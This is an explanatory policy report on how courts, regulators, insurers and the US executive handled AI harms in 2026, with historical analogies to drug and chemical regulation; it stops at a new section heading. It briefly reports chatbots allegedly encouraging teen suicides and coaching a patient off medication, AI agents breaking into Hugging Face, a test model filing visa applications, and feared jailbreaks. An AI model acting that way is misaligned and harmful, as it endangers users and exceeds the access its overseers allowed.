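Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had held sexualized conversations with him and encouraged him to take his life. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had allegedly helped launch and sustain the service.

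Judge Anne Conway dismissed some claims in May 2025 but let most of the case continue. The defendants had argued that product liability did not apply because a chatbot is a service. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, Conway rejected that argument because Garcia's claims concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

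Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for defendants, describes the question as still open. The disagreement is partly about the stage of the case. Conway was deciding whether the suit could continue, and accepted the product claims only as far as they concerned the chatbot's design.

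The defendants also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Conway allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued for an immediate appeal, saying AI output deserves the same protection as expression created with any other tool. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, says in Bloomberg's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the law doesn't protect all speech. If higher courts side with FIRE, many lawsuits over what chatbots tell people could fail, even if the developer was careless.

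Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others in January 2026. The terms are secret, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The settlement may have compensated the family, but it left the main legal questions unanswered. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges. Because the agreement is confidential, other developers can't learn from it what the defendants should have done differently.

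### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also argued that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

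OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, which it attributes at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he reported having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). As far as public reports show, *Raine* is still undecided. In February 2026, a judge combined it with eleven other California cases and suspended them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a November review of the litigation, mentions no judgment.

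OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose their strict product liability claims but might still win on negligence. In litigation over social media, a California judge ruled that the platforms weren't products but let negligence claims continue. A jury later held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and in June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta expects to win on appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished harmful design from harmful content. That distinction helped the plaintiffs overcome Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. It may be harder to draw for a chatbot, whose design largely consists of how it selects words.

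The California Supreme Court has also limited negligence claims. In a 2026 case about HIV drugs, it refused to hold a manufacturer liable for delaying a safer alternative to a drug that was not defective. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* describes the court's worry that juries would judge old decisions with hindsight. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, families will have to show what was wrong with the model their relative used, not just that the company could have released a safer one sooner.

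A developer's voluntary rules can help courts hold it to account. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. They cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users can't override the Model Spec's rule on copyrighted text but can override its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection their daughter needed. If courts accept this argument, voluntary rules will gain some legal force, and companies will have another reason to keep them vague. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it no longer offers the model involved.

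### Who can sue over the incidents of 2026?

On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-misuse law, which prohibits knowingly entering a computer system without permission, and it wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from doing so again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

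LASST anticipates the defence that the agents acted on their own. California has barred that argument since January 2026 in cases where AI has allegedly harmed the plaintiff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The rule is a small piece of AI-specific law, although it creates no regulator or new duty of care. Developers can still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

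The identity of the plaintiff may be a bigger obstacle. LASST acknowledges that, as far as it knows, nobody's AI has hacked it. It relies instead on California's unfair competition law, under which a private plaintiff must generally have lost money or property. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face had indicated that it would not. Hugging Face would have had a much stronger case, and it might also have been able to sue for breach of contract, because OpenAI was one of its customers. But a company can have good commercial reasons not to sue a customer, and if it doesn't sue, a court may never examine an attack that mattered to many other people.

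Courts can sometimes act before a final judgment. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for about three weeks while he considered a longer order, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Blocking one person's account is far easier for a judge than deciding whether a company may train a new model, which requires technical expertise that few courts have.

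### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. On 28 September he asked the court to stop them from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court agreed, it would exercise a power over development that no American statute on frontier AI grants. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, reports the request but no decision.

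Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They accuse it of promoting ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to harm, and of collecting children's data without adequate safeguards. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, and that some also want OpenAI to delete data. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

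Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states suing OpenAI did not have to wait for Congress. The states also do not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Large sums are possible. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But consumer law mainly covers what a company tells its customers and how it treats them. The states cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, but a company that openly admits its risks is harder to accuse of deception.

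The FTC has similar powers at national level under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In September 2026 an official confirmed an industry-wide FTC investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

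The FTC can demand documents and testimony, so it may learn more than a developer wants to reveal. But it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It must obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The orders themselves can be severe, as in 2021, when one required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, the FTC would probably need to prove unfairness, because the agents' conduct did not in itself mislead a customer.

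### Europe's two directives

The EU has resolved some of these questions through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses.

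Htin highlights another presumption for AI systems so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving the case. The victim must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer can present evidence to rebut the presumption. The presumption directly addresses the problem of hidden evidence, but it applies only to products that enter the market after the deadline.

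The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not use it because it is a company, nor could a job applicant whom software unfairly rejects, because the directive does not cover lost opportunities.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped both of them. It would have let companies as well as individuals claim for any damage that national law recognizes. They would have had to prove fault, but courts could often have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims outside product liability therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

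### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A court can't collect more money than a company has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. Liability therefore gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have. The table shows what this developer would gain from three precautions if it were liable for any harm it caused.

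| Precaution | Reduction in expected harm | Developer's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Halves the probability | $500 million | $50 million |
| Halves the size of the disaster | $500 million | Nothing |

If $50 billion in damages would bankrupt a developer, it has no financial reason to keep a disaster from reaching $100 billion. This is worrying for AI, where many precautions, such as isolating a test environment, could limit how far a failure spreads.

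A negligence rule can reduce the problem. Suppose it costs $80 million to halve the probability of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would save only $50 million by taking the precaution, so it would skip it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care isn't liable, so it would save the full $100 million and take the precaution. That advantage disappears if the court doesn't know which precautions to require, and Htin considers this a serious problem with AI.

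Google and Meta own far more than $10 billion, so they can afford most ordinary claims. The judgment-proof problem mainly affects smaller developers and disasters too large for any company to pay for. People who want binding rules for frontier models worry mainly about those disasters.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages that reflect the disaster the developer risked as well as the damage it caused.

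For example, suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could compensate, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose the weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor incident first. If courts awarded $10 billion after each such incident, the developer's expected payment would also be $1 billion, and it would have reason to fix the weakness before releasing the model.

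Weil's proposal faces serious legal objections. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would also award them without such fault. If the minor incident caused $10 million of damage, the award would be 1,000 times as large. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional, and in 2007 that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who aren't parties to the case. The near-miss rule would go further and penalize harm that never happened. Legislators could change the fault requirement by ordinary statute, but not the constitutional limits.

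The award would also depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If a court assumed a chance of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil can reasonably reply that ignoring the risk amounts to treating its probability as zero, which is probably a worse guess.

Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. A possible $10 billion award would discourage developers from looking for incidents even more than a reporting deadline does, so Weil's proposal would need a duty to monitor and report. It would also need someone willing to sue, and Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff for the most serious known near miss of 2026, declined to do so.

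### Do insurers reward safety?

Insurance can turn a remote risk into a regular expense. Htin explains that an insurer can charge a careless company more, and that the company will adopt a safety measure if it saves more on premiums than the measure costs. For example, a $2 million monitoring system that reduces the annual premium by $3 million would pay for itself within a year. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they may notice a pattern that one developer has missed or would like to hide.

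An insurer can reward safety in this way only if it knows which developers are safer. AI models change every few months and serious claims are rare, so past losses are a poor guide. Some insurers have decided to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion gives a wealthy company more reason to be careful, because it has to pay for accidents itself, but the victims of a poor company may get nothing.

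Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, paying when a model falls short of its provider's guarantee. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched cover through the Lloyd's market for losses from AI tools that stop working as they should. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard, which gives customers a direct incentive to meet that standard. These products are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI tools, and there is little public evidence that premiums have changed how frontier developers train or test their models.

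Insurance policies also cap payouts. An insurer that covers losses up to $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so it faces the same distorted incentive as Shavell's developer. Moody's tells casualty insurers, who cover injuries to other people, that AI is a familiar kind of risk if it spreads slowly and its dangers emerge gradually. It contrasts this with a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity.

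Legislators could require developers to carry much more insurance, as Shavell and Weil have suggested. This would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers before selling them a policy. If no insurer would cover a model, the requirement could keep it off the market. Insurers would then be deciding which models are too dangerous to release, without having to answer to the public.

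## What happens when a government controls AI releases without a statute?

In June 2026, an order from the US government kept a frontier model off the market, which no insurer is known to have done. Congress had not given any agency the job of approving AI models, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any such approval. Officials relied instead on export controls and requests, and the result for the companies looked a lot like licensing.

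### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June followed months of debate within the administration. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting AI models like new drugs. In May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their competition with China. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added the clause disclaiming compulsory licensing, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

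Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. If a model scores above a threshold, the NSA's director can designate it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

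Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also covers only cyber capabilities, so being able to help somebody make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be long before any public release. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a more critical Just Security article, points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model. If the developer and the government agreed, the public might never get the model.

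Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the administration has also kept the rules of the process secret. The agencies had until 1 August to write them and reportedly finished in early August. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' consent for its tests.

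The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the voluntary process could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The process could also create a new risk, because government systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract hackers.

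### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, a model with fewer safety filters that Anthropic offered only to selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model.

Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad. American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive therefore covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported.

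Late that Friday, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide but kept its older models available. The directive did not order it to shut the models down for everyone, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic reportedly had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

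Anthropic shut the models down the same day it received the directive, so it had hours at most to decide how to comply. It may have had an informal warning, since Politico reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions those requests and reports that the government issued the directive because officials feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards against misuse.

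Anthropic called the weakness narrow and the directive a possible "misunderstanding". It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The law firm considers the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

A ban based on nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, which works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have obeyed the directive and still let any US citizen exploit the weakness. Its foreign engineers would have lost access to the model they might have needed to repair. The ban did address one serious danger, that foreign governments' hackers would use the model. But most of the protection against other attackers came from the worldwide shutdown, which the directive had not required.

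The government relaxed the ban in stages. In late June it let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced the announcement on his blog.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic announced that it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and dedicate research teams to the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. Bove reports these as commitments by Anthropic, not as formal conditions for lifting the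 controls.

Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and relied on federal contracts. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the government gave little or no justification for the controls. Without a fuller explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic repaired a serious weakness or whether officials settled for its promise to cooperate.

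### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, while the controls on Fable were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but the government asked it to limit the launch, and OpenAI told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

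The request delayed permission for a broad launch by 12 days. OpenAI had no known legal duty to agree, and the agencies were not due to finish the voluntary framework until August. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress by Adam Conner, who later listed the open questions, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every developer. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that is critical of Trump, but the order of events supports his point. It doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, because the company may also have wanted a good relationship with the government or more time to protect critical systems.

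The government's role in choosing early users matters commercially as well as for safety. A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems before criminals get the same model, while a rival bank has to wait. Someone has to decide who gets access first, and infrastructure operators are a sensible choice, but the order does not define "trusted partner". Conner imagines a president giving early access to one party's campaign organization and denying it to the other's. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the framework is unpublished.

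The article on the "chokepoint state" argues that leading developers may benefit from this arrangement too, because they help design the process and the government's approval could strengthen their position against smaller competitors. The article cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status.

### Is a demand binding if it is "not optional"?

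On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The task force made its first demand five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department.

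The task force stated that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

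The five functions of binding oversight help to separate this demand from the order and the export controls.

| Function | Executive Order 14409 | Directive on Fable 5 | Task force's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None for developers | Yes, under export-control law | No law named |
| Information | Model access if the developer agrees | None known in the directive; Anthropic later offered model access | Immediate disclosure of incidents |
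| Power to stop | None | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | None named |
| Penalty | None | Civil and criminal penalties under export law | None named |
| Remedy | None | None for customers who lost access | Companies told to repair the harm, but victims gained no new claim |

Only one of the three, the export-control directive, was binding. The task force called its demand a "critical national security obligation" and referred to a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers. The memorandum seems to be the White House Accord, which is unenforceable and has only six signatories, although the demand covers all AI companies.

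The task force's demand is also too vague for a company to be sure it has complied. It does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or specify what a report must contain. A company could defend reporting a trivial error to be safe, or leaving out a serious one. California's SB 53 covers far fewer events, but it defines them, so a developer can show that it complied.

A company that ignores the demand could still be punished. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato. This gives companies a reason to report incidents, but also to stay on good terms with officials, which doesn't necessarily make their AI safer. Officials can choose which company to punish, so two developers with similar incidents could be treated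 very differently.

By early December the task force had made plans and held meetings but had not issued a reporting rule. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) adds in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael was to build the reporting system, and that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg.

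On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton. It targets foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). A developer whose own model accidentally breaks into a company does not obviously fit any of these groups.

The White House task force met again in mid-November. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the administration had still not announced mandatory reporting. When the task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, both repeated the government's view that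 recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Who holds the government to account?

In June the government held Anthropic accountable for a possible weakness in its model, but it was much less clear who could hold the Commerce Department accountable if it had misjudged the danger or acted for political reasons.

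The Cato Institute argues that the executive has not published criteria for blocking a model, does not have to give its reasons, and offers no appeal. It worries that a president could use this power against a company whose chatbot is "too woke" or spreads what officials consider misinformation. Because Cato regards many uses of AI as expression protected by the First Amendment, it sees a risk that a safety measure could become a way to censor speech.

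The claim that there is no appeal is slightly too strong, because a company can still argue in court that a decision violated the Constitution. Commerce's export powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most of the department's export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk did lead to litigation in federal court. But even a successful suit over Fable would probably have ended long after the controls did, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue.

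The export controls may have been retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against that, because it suggests officials worried about powerful cyber models in general. However, OpenAI received a request and kept a limited launch, whereas Anthropic received a directive and lost all its customers for two models. That difference might reflect the jailbreak, Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable, or its bad relationship with the administration. It would be easier to judge whether the controls were retaliation if the government had published its reasons.

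Congress could demand such reasons. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework, and Conner wants hearings on the Fable controls and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The Democrats will control the committees from January and can then issue subpoenas. A hearing could expose an abuse but would not bring a model back on sale.

### Should Congress turn the informal system into law?

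The administration presents its approach as a way to improve security without stifling companies. In the order, it criticizes "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to get the best and most secure technology into use rapidly. Speed is an advantage of executive power. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, while Congress had debated frontier safety for months without passing a law. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared, a slower process might have left the model available to attackers for weeks.

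A statute can let officials act quickly once it exists. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency halts almost immediately after enactment, and Congress could require the government to justify a halt within days. The need for speed is therefore a better defence of what officials did in June, when they had no AI statute to use, than of continuing without one. Even Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

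Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In its June statement, it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's release). A company that has just lost two products would probably prefer clearer rules, but those rules would also help competitors, customers and courts see whether officials had applied one standard to everyone.

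*Trump Drew the Right Map* faults the administration for not making the review before release compulsory, because a voluntary process can't control a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. It argues that cybersecurity is a good place to start because testing whether a model can exploit a software flaw is relatively objective.

This argument works better for measuring a model's capabilities than for deciding what to do about them. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how easily users could get around Fable's safeguards and how much damage that would allow. If testing had been compulsory, the NSA would have tested Fable before its release, but somebody would still have had to decide how bad a jailbreak must be to justify keeping a model from the public. Anthropic's proposed severity scale was an attempt to answer that question.

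The other Just Security article opposes making the current process compulsory, on the grounds that this would entrench an alliance between the White House and a few large developers, who would continue to decide which companies count as trusted. This objection is persuasive against a law that only adds penalties to the existing framework, but less so against one that also defines trusted partners, requires the procedure to be published and lets an independent court review decisions. The tests could stay classified, since judges can examine secret evidence in closed sessions.

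Conner's proposal resembles this second kind of law. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Cato puts more weight on limiting the government's power in the first place, but both think tanks object to a president who can block a model without explaining why.

A new AI law might not end the informal system. The Commerce Department would still have its export powers, and officials could still make requests that a company hesitates to refuse. Conner therefore wants the safeguards to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whichever legal power the government uses. Those safeguards would have covered the directive on Fable. A law that covers what happened to OpenAI would be harder to write, because the government only made a request.

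## What happened in other industries that went years without binding rules?

In June 2026, officials restricted an AI model using export controls, which were written for another purpose. American drug inspectors did something similar in 1937, because they had no power to remove a medicine from sale for being poisonous. Several industries have operated for years with weak safety rules or none, and some fared much better than others.

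People remember disasters better than dangers that never materialized, so a list of famous accidents would make every delay in regulation look deadly. The table instead covers four American cases chosen for their different outcomes.

| Case | Length of the gap | Harm | What ended the gap | What nobody could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 32 years, from the 1906 drug law to its replacement in 1938 | More than 100 deaths from one medicine in 1937 | The deaths, with a bill already in Congress | The deaths |
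| Industrial chemicals | 40 years of a law that was hard to use, 1976–2016 | Exposure to asbestos and other substances, with no reliable total | A reform that both parties and the industry supported | Slow diseases and lasting pollution |
| Nuclear plant operation | About 22 years, from the first large civilian plant in 1957 to 1979 | A partial meltdown with no confirmed deaths | The accident | The reactor and much of the public's trust |
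| Recombinant DNA | About 3 years, 1973–1976, for publicly funded research | None known | Safety rules attached to grants | Some lost research time |

### Medicines before 1938

The 1906 drug law let the federal government act against false claims about a medicine's ingredients. It didn't require companies to test new medicines for safety or get approval to sell them. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the law was widely recognized as obsolete by the 1930s, but that a replacement bill stalled in Congress for five years.

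In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was safe. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Some of them had taken it for a sore throat.

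Massengill had described the ingredients truthfully and had broken the law only by using the word "elixir", which was reserved for drugs that contained ethanol. If the company had called its product a "solution", the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably have had no legal basis for seizing it. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons, and the remaining 2% caused the deaths.

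President Roosevelt signed a new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Congress could act that quickly partly because it already had a bill. But the public outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. Five years of debate had therefore not produced the rule that might have prevented the deaths. Even if Congress passes none of the AI bills of 2026 before a serious accident, they could similarly help it act quickly afterward, but they may address the wrong danger.

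Under the 1938 law, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead, much as a developer could under the proposed American AI Security Act. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used the agency's power under the law to ask repeatedly for more evidence about thalidomide. Her requests kept the drug off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress replaced the automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA actively approve each drug.

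Massengill's owner pleaded guilty to 174 counts of adulterating and misbranding the medicine, and the company paid more than half a million dollars in claims without admitting liability, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*.

### Industrial chemicals after 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over industrial chemicals, but it let more than 62,000 existing substances stay on the market without a safety review. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the law: the EPA had little power to make companies test their chemicals, and it could restrict an existing chemical only in the "least burdensome" way that would control the risk.

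The agency's 1989 ban on asbestos failed the second requirement, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned it two years later. The judges acknowledged that asbestos was hazardous but ruled that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures such as labels or partial bans, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. *TSCA Reform* (Pearson, 2016) reports that by 2016 the EPA had restricted or banned only five existing chemicals or chemical groups under the act, including asbestos. That is fewer than one in 10,000 of the substances the act had left in use.

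Congress rewrote the act in 2016. The EPA must now screen existing chemicals instead of presuming them safe, and it must assess their risks without considering costs. The new version also dropped the "least burdensome" test, according to National Law Review. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. That was 35 years after the first ban, and opponents challenged the new one in the same court. The Fifth Circuit scheduled arguments for 1 June 2026, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Ten Years After TSCA Reform*.

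The harm caused by the weak law is hard to measure. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure and killed about 2,500 Americans a year between 1999 and 2015. Many of them had breathed in the fibres before the 1976 act existed. Lawsuits and workplace rules had also sharply reduced asbestos use by the 1990s, so the court's 1991 decision can explain only some of the later deaths. But nobody could undo the exposure that continued. Pollution can also outlast a successful ban. PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, still contaminate some American riverbeds, although Congress ordered an end to their production in the 1976 act.

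This case shows why the details of AI law matter. A regulator that must prove danger before it can act, but can't order the tests that would reveal it, may accomplish little in 40 years. The "imminent catastrophic risk" standard in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could create a similar problem. The EU's AI Act is stricter on existing products than the American chemicals law was, because it gives general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two extra years to comply rather than a permanent exemption from review.

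### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

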